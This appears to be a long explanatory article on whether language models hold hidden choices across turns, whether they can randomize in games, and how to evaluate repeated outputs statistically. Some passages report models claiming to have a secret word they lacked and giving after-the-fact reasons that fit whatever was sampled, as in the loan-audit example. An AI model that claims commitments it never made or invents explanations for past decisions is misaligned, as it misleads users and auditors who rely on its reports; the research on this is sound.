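| A private notepad, rewritten after every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The retrieval systems helped little in Hangman because they stored the rules and the guesses, neither of which contained the secret. With the notepad, a second call to the model updates a hidden text after each reply, and the software adds this text to the next prompt. One notepad held the word "planet", the number of lives left and the letters guessed so far. Shanahan and colleagues had suggested this kind of hidden record in a 2023 footnote.

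The notepad usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full private reasoning needed. The smaller Qwen3 model's consistency in Hangman was 92 percent when the software forced it to update its notes, but only 12 percent when the model could decide when to rewrite them.

A model can host a single game well and still score low on this test. Suppose exactly five words fit and a perfect late host considers them equally likely. It confirms the revealed word with probability 1/5 and rejects all four others with probability (4/5)⁴, so it passes only about 8 percent of the time, and less often if more words fit. The scores of 2 to 12 percent for agents with only the conversation are therefore about what a host would get even if no single player could fault it.

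High scores can also be misleading. A late host that favors one condition with probability 0.7 and splits the rest equally among four others would pass about 36 percent of the time without storing anything. Baldelli and colleagues found strong favorites of this kind. The larger GPT-OSS model repeatedly chose "planet" and the disease sarcoidosis, and the smaller one most often chose "python".

The models weren't perfect late hosts either. The smaller GPT-OSS model usually rejected every candidate, including the one it had revealed, while the larger one often confirmed several words in Hangman. The smaller Qwen3 model tended to reveal the diagnosis early, which probably explains why it scored only 18 percent even with the notepad. Forking after two, six or eight turns made little difference for the larger GPT-OSS model, which scored 8 to 18 percent with only the conversation and 96 to 98 percent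 with the notepad.

In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues also played short games with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All three claimed to have a word, answered a guess about it, and then admitted that they had none. These admissions are weak evidence, much weaker than Gemini's two different words, because the researchers had told the models to admit it if they couldn't see the word in the conversation.

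### Number-guessing tests from 2025

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then asked about just one number, such as "is it 7?" They asked each of the ten questions 200 times, in separate conversations, and added up the ten rates of "yes". If an honest host has chosen a number, the total must be 1 on average, because exactly one number is right each time.

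Eleven of the 17 models had totals at or near 0, so a user who guessed a number straight away would almost never be right. These models fail even the weaker requirement that their answers have the same distribution as those of some honest early host, whether or not they keep a secret. A user could discover this by playing many ordinary games.

A model can have a total of 1 without having chosen a number, since a late host that says yes to each of ten numbers with probability 1/10 also has that total. Llama 3.1 8B had a total of 0.98, and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o had 1.085, more than half of it from the number 7. The same version of GPT-4o had a total of 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty, so its total was probably close to 1 with ten numbers by luck.

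Huang and colleagues also looked for contradictions in long games. A model had to choose an object and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, and GPT-4o did so in 86.5 percent. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models having no secret object in mind. But when they told GPT-4o its object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5 percent of games, so mistakes in the comparisons must explain much of the failure.

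Models look more consistent in shorter games. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a model picks a word from a list and answers up to 20 questions about it. Gemini 2.0 Pro avoided contradictions in 95.5 percent of games. A late host that checks its earlier answers carefully would get a perfect score on this test, so the result shows that the model can stay consistent but not when it picked its word.

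### Mistaking a later report for an earlier choice

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, forked the conversation after every turn to ask which of ten options the model had selected. GPT-4o's answer changed in 43 percent of turns when the options were numbers and 23 percent when they were things such as animals. The temperature was set to zero, which was meant to rule out random sampling. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model's hidden goal drifts during the conversation.

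Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that there may have been no goal to drift. He uses "deferred commitment" to name the mistake of treating a later report of a choice, or a later explanation for it, as proof that the choice or the reason existed earlier. Suppose a model is told to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then contains the same text, so the model is in the same state each time. If it later reports 3 in one run and 7 in another, the difference must have arisen after "DONE".

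He tested this with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the prompt only told the models to choose secretly, their later answers were spread over all ten options and changed from turn to turn, much as Luo and colleagues had observed. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability and the drift almost disappeared, so they could hold to a choice once they had one.

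The argument from identical states rules out a choice that differs between runs, but not a preference that is the same in every run, as with the host that always plays "planet". Luo and colleagues reduced drift in one model from 37 to 14 percent of turns by training it to keep its later answers close to its first one. This training may have given the model a steadier preference without giving it a memory of any particular choice.

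The model's internal state at the earlier time would be better evidence of an earlier choice. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) describes a way to predict from a model's internal activity which of two conflicting documents it will follow. The prediction is almost perfect when the model is about to answer, but much weaker at the end of the prompt. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) tracks a model's scores for "yes" and "no" as it writes and reports that the model's preference settles before the answer appears. Both results concern commitment within a single reply, which is different from keeping a secret across turns when nothing in the text records it.

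### Tutoring, sealed bids and stated reasons

The medical game resembles a real use of chat models, in which a student practices diagnosis on a simulated patient. A model that settles the patient's condition only when asked may be good enough for one student in one session, provided the symptoms are realistic and some condition fits them all. But if a teacher copies the session halfway through, asks the copy for the condition and uses the answer as the marking key, the student could lose marks for a correct diagnosis, because her own session may end at a different condition. Two students who continue from the same opening and compare notes could likewise find that their patients had different conditions.

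In a sealed-bid auction, when an agent chooses its bid matters even in a single conversation, because new information arrives between the supposed choice and the reveal. Suppose an item is worth $100 to an agent's owner, the highest bid wins, and the winner pays what she bid. The agent reports that it has chosen a bid but records none. It then sees that its only rival has bid $60 and claims to have chosen $61. An agent that had committed to $80 would have paid $80. The auctioneer should therefore collect every bid, or a hash of each bid combined with a random string, before opening any.

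Explanations of past actions raise the same issue. Shkolnikov asked his models why they had chosen an option, and the reasons they gave fit whichever option sampling had produced. When the prompt had supplied a reason along with the choice, the models repeated it. Suppose a bank's assistant rejects a loan application and an auditor asks why. If she regenerates the explanation several times and gets low income in one version and a short credit history in another, she shouldn't treat either as a record of how the assistant decided. Getting the same explanation every time wouldn't show how it decided either, because the model may just consistently favor that explanation. Reasoning that the bank saved at the time of the decision is better evidence, since it at least existed before she asked.

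## Opponents who learn the odds, and whether language models can mix

In matching pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same moment. The guesser wins a dollar from the hider if the coins match and pays him a dollar if they don't. If the hider shows each side with probability ½, knowing this doesn't help the guesser, because heads and tails each win half the time. If she could see the hider's coin before showing her own, she would win a dollar every round.

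A cue that partly predicts the coin has a value in between. If the cue is right with probability *c*, at least one half, the guesser earns 2*c* − 1 dollars a round on average, so a cue that is right 60 percent of the time is worth 20 cents a round. A hider who shows heads 60 percent of the time loses the same 20 cents on average to a guesser who knows his odds. An even split is the equilibrium because it is the only mix that gives the guesser no advantage from knowing the odds.

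*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (2018) treats such cases as one family of games, in which the first player's actions are divided into groups and the second player sees only which group the chosen action belongs to. If all the actions are in one group, this is the ordinary game with simultaneous moves, and if each action has its own group, the second player sees exactly which action was chosen.

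### Draws that leak

A hider playing 100 rounds can flip a coin each round, or flip it 100 times the night before and write down the results. The two methods are realization equivalent against a guesser who sees only the coins the hider shows. But a guesser who finds the list can win every round, whereas glimpsing one fresh flip guarantees a win only in that round. A sampler's seed works like the list, so an operator who fixes it in advance has to keep it secret.

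Policies that give each item the same probability can perform differently if an opponent sees part of the outcome. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two guards and four targets. If the attacker hits target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if it is guarded and loses 2 if it is not. For targets 3 and 4, she gains 2 or loses 1. Without a leak, she does best by guarding targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, which makes every attack worth 0 on average. The table shows what happens if the attacker can first see whether target 1 has a guard.

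| How the defender places the two guards | Her average if he sees nothing | Her average if he sees target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 (probability 2/3) or targets 3 and 4 (1/3) | 0 | −4/3 |
| Any of the six pairs, most often targets 1 and 2 (10/27) | 0 | −8/9 |
| Always target 1, plus target 2 (5/9), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | −1/3 | −1/3 |

The first two policies guard each target with the same probability. But under the first, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are open. The third policy protects best against this leak. Target 1 always has a guard, so the attacker learns nothing by looking at it, but the defender loses 1/3 even if nobody looks.

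### Auctions before and after the coin

Auction designers want bidders to bid what an item is worth to them. *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski and Dughmi, 2009) distinguishes two versions of this goal for randomized auctions. An auction is truthful in expectation if an honest bid gives the bidder her highest average profit over the auctioneer's random draws. It is universally truthful if the auctioneer in effect draws one of several fixed auctions and honest bidding is best in each of them, so that it remains best even for a bidder who knows the draw.

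A small example shows the difference. A seller draws a number between 0 and 100 at random, and a single bidder gets the item if her bid in dollars is above it. Under one rule she pays half her bid, and under the other she pays the number. If she values the item at $60 and bids *b*, her average profit under either rule is

$$\frac{b}{100}\left(60-\frac{b}{2}\right)$$

This is highest at *b* = 60, so both rules are truthful in expectation. Now suppose she learns the number before she bids. If she pays half her bid and the number is 20, she does best to bid just over $20 and pay about $10, instead of bidding $60 and paying $30. If the number is 70, she does best to bid just over $70 and pay about $35, although an honest bid would lose. If she pays the number itself, she can't improve on an honest bid in either case.

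Risk aversion also breaks the weaker guarantee. *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2010) states that truthfulness in expectation suits only bidders known to be risk neutral. Under the half-bid rule, a bidder whose utility is the square root of her profit does better by bidding $80 than $60, because the higher chance of winning outweighs the smaller profit. Under the other rule, her best bid is still $60.

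Universal truthfulness is also easier to audit. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) shows that an auditor can check each fixed rule in the mixture separately, but leaves open whether an efficient check exists for truthfulness in expectation. For two bidders and one item, *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy* (2010) shows how to convert any auction that is truthful in expectation into a universally truthful one, so requiring the stronger guarantee excludes nothing. The conversion can fail with three bidders.

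The stronger guarantee can be harder to achieve in larger auctions. Dobzinski and Dughmi study a variant of an auction for many identical items and prove that a universally truthful auction needs exponential communication to guarantee appreciably more than half of the best possible total value. An auction that is truthful only in expectation can come as close to the best total as the designer likes, in reasonable time.

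### Adversaries that react

An online algorithm must handle each request before it sees the next. Computer scientists judge it against an adversary who picks the worst requests, and the value of randomization depends on what the adversary can see. An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but fixes the whole list of requests in advance. An adaptive adversary chooses each request after seeing what the algorithm has done so far.

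Suppose a server keeps 9 of 10 documents in fast memory. When someone requests the missing one, the server loads it and drops another. If it always drops the document that has gone unused the longest, an oblivious adversary can cause a miss every time by requesting the ten documents in order, over and over. If it drops one of the nine at random, the same sequence causes a miss on about one request in five in the long run. An adaptive adversary requests whichever document is missing, so every request is a miss and randomization gives no protection.

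This adversary can use the server's past draws because they determine what is in memory now. In matching pennies, by contrast, past flips don't help the guesser if the hider flips afresh each round. A fixed list of test prompts behaves like an oblivious adversary, and a tester who writes each prompt after reading the last reply is an adaptive one.

### Foster's two tasks

An agent gets the benefit of a mixed strategy only if it can choose suitable odds and then carry them out. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, a preprint dated November 2026, tests the two abilities separately. The first task is a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. Row's prize comes first in each cell:

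| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $800, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

Column is indifferent between Left and Right only if Row plays Top half the time. Row is indifferent only if Column plays Left with probability 1/*k*, where *k* is Row's largest prize divided by the base prize of $100. Here *k* is 8, but Foster also used values of 2 and 4, and base prizes of $10 and $1,000. Raising Row's largest prize should therefore change how often Column plays Left, while Row should still play Top half the time. People find this counterintuitive. In the 2001 experiment from which Foster took the game, 96 percent of human Row players chose Top when *k* was 8.

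The second task has no opponent and no prizes. The model is prompted to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. The task uses nine probabilities, from 1/100 to 99/100.

Foster tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). He wrote each problem in 12 versions, combining three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and both orders of listing them. For each version, he collected 40 valid replies from each open-weight model and 10 from each commercial model, each in a fresh conversation. This gave 480 replies per open-weight model and 120 per commercial model for each stated probability. For each combination of role and *k* in the game, the totals across the three base prizes were 1,440 and 360.

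### Even splits that came from the prompts

With reasoning switched on, all six models favored Top when they played Row and their own prize was large. At *k* = 8 they chose it in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, much like the human players.

At *k* = 2, all six models almost always chose the first-listed action. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its replies, and each of the others did so in more than 96 percent. Because Foster balanced the prompts by listing Top first in half of the versions, each model chose Top in 49 to 50 percent of replies, close to the equilibrium probability of one half.

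An opponent who knows the order of the list can predict the model's choice almost perfectly. But an operator who privately shuffles the list before each decision would get a real even split from the same model, because the shuffle supplies the randomness. This works only when the model's preferred position happens to match the odds the operator wants.

The same prompt didn't always produce the same answer. As Column at *k* = 2, with a base prize of $100, Qwen3.8 chose Left in 17.5 to 80 percent of its replies, depending on the version of the prompt, and Gemini in 20 to 80 percent. Gemma 4 and Haiku also varied as Column at higher *k*, and their overall shares came fairly close to equilibrium. Foster read 30 of their Column replies. The models worked out an equilibrium mix in all 30, though Haiku got its own part wrong in two. When they chose Right, it was mainly because Right had the larger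 weight, and when they chose Left, it was because Left raised the players' joint earnings. Their choices varied with the argument they settled on in each reply, and they didn't try to randomize in any of the 30.

In one Row reply, Gemma 4 wrote that equilibrium play would mean flipping a coin, added "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top. Picking one action is defensible for a single decision, since every action earns the same against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. It becomes a weakness when many users send the same model the same prompt. At equilibrium, two replies to the same prompt would agree half the time. For Row decisions with reasoning, they agreed at least 90 percent of the time in every case except Gemini's at *k* = 4, where the figure was 57 percent.

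### Told the odds, they take the likelier action

A model could fail the game because it picks the wrong odds, but that can't explain failure in the second task. With reasoning on and unequal odds, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 of their replies, and Nemotron did in all but 46. Haiku and Gemini chose it in all 960 replies, and Luna in all but 6.

Results were less uniform at even odds. Luna chose the letter named in the instruction in 84 percent of replies, and Haiku did so in 63 percent. Gemini chose it in 51 percent overall, but in 35 percent when that letter came first in the list and 67 percent when it came second.

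Reasoning made choices more predictable. Qwen3.8's average error across the nine probabilities was 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned first. The reasoning texts suggest that imaginary random draws are the cause. By a keyword count, Gemma 4 described the outcome of such a draw in about 65 percent of its replies and Nemotron in 82 percent. The model writes whatever result comes most naturally, which apparently almost always selects the more likely letter.

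Higher temperature didn't solve the problem either. Foster varied it only for immediate answers from the open-weight models. Raising it from 0.25 to 1 cut Qwen3.8's error from 17.6 to 9.1 points, but raising it further to 1.25 didn't help. Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter at temperatures that gave reliably valid answers. Nemotron, by contrast, chose the named letter 56 percent of the time even when the prompt gave it a probability of 1/100.

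### Shown their past choices, they keep count

Foster then asked for ten decisions in a row and showed each model its earlier choices. At even odds, this brought the named letter's share to between 49 and 55 percent for every model except Nemotron. But these five models switched letters from one decision to the next 80 to 99 percent of the time, while independent draws would switch half the time. In matching pennies, a guesser who always expected a switch would earn 60 to 98 cents a round from them.

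The totals were also too regular. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences and 46 of Qwen3.8's contained each letter exactly five times. Independent draws would produce that split in only about 12 of 48. When the named letter had a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 in 41. Once the named letter has appeared three times in such a sequence, an opponent who expects this pattern can predict every remaining letter. The other four models mostly kept choosing the likelier letter.

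Models behave similarly when they give several answers in one reply. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked for two answers at a time and found that the second tended to compensate for the first. When they asked for ten answers, each with a 15 percent chance of being "1", four of five models clustered heavily around exactly one "1". This may explain an apparently contrary result in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), where language models' samples sometimes matched a target distribution more closely than truly random samples did, as would happen if the models were filling a quota.

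### What a random-number tool fixes

In the last treatment, the models could request a random number between 0 and 1 and choose how to use it. Foster measured the average error in the stated-probability task and the extra payoff available to an opponent in the game. The gains are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, with 95 percent confidence intervals in the last column.

| Model | Error without tool (points) | Error with tool (points) | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
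|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 21.5% | 3.9% (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 24.1% | 11.1% (8.9 to 13.3) |
| Nemotron | 18.7 | 1.0 | 56.2% | 13.7% (10.1 to 17.3) |
| Haiku | 16.8 | 2.1 | 25.8% | −1.5% (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 23.6% | 3.7% (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Gemini | 15.5 | 3.0 | 15.9% | 6.6% (4.0 to 9.2) |

The tool almost solved the second task. Even a perfect randomizer would show an average error of about 1.3 points with the open-weight sample and 2.5 with the commercial one.

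In the game, the models also had to decide whether to draw a number and what odds to apply. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98 percent of its decisions at *k* = 2 but in only 7 percent at higher *k*, where it kept choosing Top as Row. Nemotron nearly always drew a number but used the wrong odds as Column, choosing Left in about 31 percent of replies at *k* = 8 instead of 12.5 percent. Haiku also nearly always drew a number, and it came close to equilibrium.

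Foster concludes that an opponent could still profit from four of the six models. This count depends partly on sample size. Luna's estimated gain is almost the same as Qwen3.8's, but Luna gave a quarter as many replies, so its interval includes zero.

As Foster suggests, an operator who knows the right odds can state them in the prompt and supply the random-number tool. The random number then appears in the transcript before the answer, so the operator must also keep the opponent from seeing that part of the transcript before he moves.

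### What the earlier studies add

Yang and Zhang found the same pattern in the previous generation of models. They asked eight models to output "1" with a stated probability, 100 times per setting. The share of "1" jumped from near 0 to near 100 percent as the stated probability crossed one half. Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to its maximum of 2 made almost no difference. At even odds, that model strongly favored some words over others, such as "sun" over "moon", but changing the stated probability from 50 to 49 percent reversed every such preference.

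They also gave five models a practical problem in which a stretch of genetic code matches two genes equally well and earlier evidence favors gene B by 60 to 40. The models calculated that they should answer A 40 percent of the time but answered B almost every time.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the gap between how well language models describe a distribution and how well they sample from it. They used total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. On five simple distributions, GPT-4o was off by 0.52 when it gave one answer per call, but by only 0.03 when it described the whole distribution in a single reply. The models weren't reliable samplers before instruction tuning, but tuning seems to widen the gap. In one family of models, the error was 0.24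 before this training and rose at each of its three stages, to 0.44.

Jang and colleagues explain that raising the temperature helps little because GPT-4o's scores for its top two answers sometimes differed by 14 points or more. Turning a 14-point gap into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting is 2.

Varying the prompt worked better. In simulated opinion surveys, shuffling the answer options and rewording the questions cut the error against real survey results by 21 percent. This helps estimate a population's opinions, but it has the same limitation as Foster's balanced prompts, since anyone who knows which wording the model received may still predict its answer.

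Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, studied whether language models choose to randomize. In each round of his game, two players each enter one of their remaining horses, and the faster horse wins. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium. Yang's software offered every model a random pick, so the model only had to decide whether to use it. The three stronger models followed the picks more often when the prompt said that random choice was the equilibrium, while the two weaker ones mostly ignored them. The stronger models also stopped randomizing against weak opponents, which is sensible against a predictable player. Each pair played only ten tournaments under each prompt, so the differences between individual models are uncertain.

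These studies agree with Foster that models can often identify the right odds but not produce them unaided. Yang and Foster also agree that giving a model random numbers doesn't ensure that it will use them.

### Hypothetical prizes and small samples

Foster's game is a one-time decision for imaginary money, and the prompt doesn't tell the model to maximize its earnings. A business agent with a standing instruction to avoid being predictable might use the tool more often. Foster's opponent is also a calculation based on replies to exactly the same prompt, including the letters and their order, which a real rival might never see. Nobody in the experiment adapted to a model over repeated rounds, so the gains are potential ones that a real rival may not find.

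Each commercial model gave only ten replies to each version. If all ten are the same, the model could still choose the other action up to about 26 percent of the time, at 95 percent confidence. With 40 identical replies, the limit is about 7 percent. Each commercial model also produced only 12 ten-decision sequences per probability.

### Testing an agent for predictability

An evaluator can turn these experiments into a test of her own agent:

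1. Fix the complete prompt, including the operator's instructions and any tools, and repeat it in fresh conversations. Forty repetitions will reveal a nearly fixed answer, but estimating a share near one half to within 5 points takes almost 400.
2. Repeat the test with other wordings, labels and orders, and look at each version separately before pooling them. An even split overall can hide a fixed answer to every prompt. (Evaluators can also split the total variation into a part between prompts and a part within them.)
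3. If the agent sees its earlier choices in use, run it in sequences. Independent draws with probability *p* switch between two actions at a rate of 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50 percent at even odds and 44 percent at one third. The totals should also vary from one sequence to the next.
4. Estimate what an opponent could gain. For each prompt, use half of the replies to pick the opponent's best action, and calculate its payoff against the other half.

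The last step needs separate halves because even a fair coin looks predictable in hindsight. Someone who bets on whichever side came up more often in ten fair flips, and scores the bet on those same flips, will appear right 62 percent of the time on average, but will be right only half the time on new flips.

An estimated gain near zero doesn't prove that the agent is safe from a better-informed opponent. The estimate for Haiku with the tool was slightly negative, but Foster's data are still consistent with a gain of up to 14.3 percent for an opponent who knows Haiku's exact odds for every prompt.

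## What repeated outputs reveal that a single output cannot

Two systems can have the same probability of failing on a single output but behave very differently over many outputs. Each output from System A has an independent 1 percent chance of failing. System B has a fault in 1 percent of its deployments, and a deployment with the fault fails every time. A single output from a randomly chosen deployment therefore has a 1 percent chance of failing under either system. Over 100 outputs from one such deployment, both systems average one failure, but the number of failures is distributed differently because System B always fails either 0 or 100 times.

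| 100 outputs from one deployment | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failure | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically 0 | 1% |

A customer with one question faces the same risk from A and B. But an operator who tests one deployment 100 times will probably see a failure from A and almost certainly none from B, so she might conclude that B is safer. If 10,000 hospitals each use the system for 100 cases, A will fail at least once at about 6,300 of them, while B will fail in every case at about 100.

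System A makes a new random draw for each output, while system B draws once, at deployment. They are realization equivalent if we define the complete course of play as one output, but not if we define it as a hundred.

### Several tries at one question

Successes can cluster in the same way. Suppose an erratic model has a 50 percent chance of solving each question on a test, independently on each try, while a steady model always solves the same half of the questions and never solves the rest. With one try per question, both score 50 percent on average. With four tries, the erratic model solves an average of 94 percent of the questions at least once but only 6 percent all four times. The steady model solves 50 percent by either measure.

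Evaluators call these scores pass@k (at least one success in *k* tries) and pass^k (*k* successes in *k* tries). If an agent attempts a task *m* times and succeeds *c* times, the usual estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}},\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

The formulas count groups of *k* among the recorded tries. Ten tries contain 210 groups of four. If five of the tries succeeded, 5 of those groups contain only successes, so pass^4 is 2.4 percent. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 6.3 percent. That shortcut is too high on average, because overestimating the success rate raises its fourth power more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

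In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured both scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests for the solutions. They ran 12 agent setups ten times on every task, making 60,000 attempts in total. The table shows two of these setups, which used different models and different surrounding software. It also shows what each would score if all 500 tasks were equally hard for it.

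| | DeepSWE | Devstral 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single try | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| At least one success in five | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| The same, if all tasks were equally hard | 88% | 99% |
| Five successes in five | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| The same, if all tasks were equally hard | 0.5% | 10% |

Both agents fall between the erratic model and the steady one. They nearly always complete some tasks, never complete others, and complete the rest only on some runs.

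The number of tries can reverse the ranking of two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares a model that has a 0.1 probability of solving each question on any try with one that always solves half the questions and never solves the others. With a single try, the first model scores 10 percent on average and the second scores 50 percent. But if a program can check the answers, as it can for formal proofs, the first model scores higher on average from the seventh try onward and eventually solves every question.

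### A hidden draw makes outputs alike

A sequence of outputs is exchangeable if reordering the results never changes their probability. Repeated answers to one prompt, each in a fresh conversation, normally have this property. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that an exchangeable sequence of successes and failures that could continue forever behaves as if it came from two stages of chance. A failure rate θ comes first, from some distribution μ, and each output then fails independently with probability θ. A particular sequence of *n* outputs with *s* failures has probability

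$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,d\mu(\theta)$$

In system A, every deployment has the same probability of failure on each output, θ = 0.01. In system B, a deployment has θ = 1 with probability 0.01 and θ = 0 otherwise. The failure rate on single outputs depends only on the average of θ, which is 0.01 for both systems. The probability that two outputs from one deployment both fail is the average of θ², which is 0.0001 for A and 0.01 for B. For three outputs it is the average of θ³, and so on, so each additional output from the same deployment can expose a difference that shorter sequences miss.

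The correlation between any two outputs that share a draw is

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}{\bar\theta(1-\bar\theta)}$$

where θ̄ is the average of θ. It is 0 for system A and 1 for system B.

De Finetti's theorem doesn't require that anyone made the hidden draw. An assistant could choose the tone of its first answer with a fair coin and then, after *n* answers, *f* of them formal, make the next one formal with probability (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This assistant has no hidden θ, and each choice depends only on its earlier answers. Yet its transcripts have the same distribution as those of an assistant that draws θ uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start and then makes each answer formal independently with probability θ. The two assistants are related in the same way as the early and late hosts in the number game.

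The theorem doesn't cover the models in Foster's experiment that filled quotas, because a hidden draw can only make outputs more alike, while a quota makes an agent less likely to repeat an answer.

### How much a correlated sample is worth

Correlated outputs carry less information about an average than independent ones do. If *n* outputs share a draw and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

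$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent outputs. This is the effective sample size. For system A it is 100 when *n* is 100, and for system B it is 1. Even a weak correlation matters in a large sample, because *n*_eff can never exceed 1/ρ however many outputs the evaluator collects from one draw.

She can avoid this limit by sampling more draws. With a budget of 1,000 outputs and a correlation of 0.1 within each deployment, the result depends on how she divides them:

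| Deployments | Outputs from each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 92 |
| 100 | 10 | 526 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The rule is to spread samples over the level at which the system makes its draw. If the draw happens in the training run, she needs several trained copies, and more conversations with one copy are a poor substitute. New draws can be expensive, though. If a new deployment costs *C* times as much as another output from an existing one, the best number of outputs per deployment is about

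$$\sqrt{C\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With *C* = 100 and ρ = 0.1, that is 30.

Sampling one output per deployment gives the most precise average for a fixed number of outputs, but it can't reveal the correlation between outputs from the same deployment. A thousand deployments sampled once each would produce about ten failures under either A or B. To distinguish them, the evaluator has to retest the ten deployments that failed. Under B they will all keep failing, while under A they almost certainly won't fail again.

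### Rare failures and clean test records

A clean test record limits the failure rate only for whatever was sampled independently, whether outputs or deployments. If the outputs are independent, 100 successes in a row put the failure rate below about 3 percent at 95 percent confidence (roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs). But if a fault affects every output from a deployment, 100 clean outputs from one deployment count as one observation, and up to 95 percent of deployments could be faulty at the same confidence level.

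To conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of deployments are faulty, an evaluator needs to test 299 deployments and find no faults. One output from each is enough if a faulty deployment always fails. If a faulty deployment fails on only a tenth of its outputs, she needs 29 outputs from each deployment to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a faulty one.

Forecasts from a small sample are weaker still. Suppose an evaluator initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely and then sees *n* independent clean outputs. Her chance of seeing no failure in the next *m* is

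$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 1,000 clean outputs, this gives a 50 percent chance that the next 1,000 are clean and a 0.1 percent chance that the next million are. These numbers depend heavily on her starting assumption, since 1,000 outputs can hardly distinguish a failure rate of one in ten thousand from one in a billion. When faults vary by deployment rather than by output, *n* and *m* have to count deployments. For a given average failure rate, a hidden draw shared by the outputs also makes a clean record more likely, so treating the outputs as independent makes that record look more reassuring than it is.

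*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this target would take about three billion hours without such an error. The paper keeps safety violations out of the overall average when scoring AI agents, because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would still have a good average.

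### Variation between questions and within them

A benchmark score can change because the evaluator picked different questions or because the model gave different answers to the same questions. Wang calls the resulting variances data variance and prediction variance. If *p*ᵢ is the chance of solving question *i*, and *p̄* is the average over *N* questions, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac1N\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2+\frac1N\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

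The left side is the total variance of a single answer to a randomly chosen question. The first sum is the data variance and the last is the prediction variance. The erratic and steady models both have a total variance of 0.25, which is all prediction variance for the erratic model and all data variance for the steady one. One answer per question can't separate the two parts, because the total depends only on *p̄*.

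Wang's companion table, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), gives the size of each part, as a standard error in percentage points, for two sets of software tasks.

| Benchmark | One model's score: total | From questions alone | Difference between two models: total | From questions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 731 tasks | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

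Because variances add, a standard error of 1.8 points from the questions and one of about 1.3 from sampling combine to give the 2.2 points for one model on SWE-bench Verified. In the difference between two models' scores, question difficulty mostly cancels, and nearly all the remaining error comes from sampling. The cancellation is strongest for closely related models. Comparing different finished models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang finds that the error from questions is typically less than half the error from sampling.

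Averaging several answers per question reduces prediction variance but not data variance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4 if the evaluator compares them question by question. In training experiments where the error from sampling answers was about six times the error from the choice of questions, averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total error to about a quarter.

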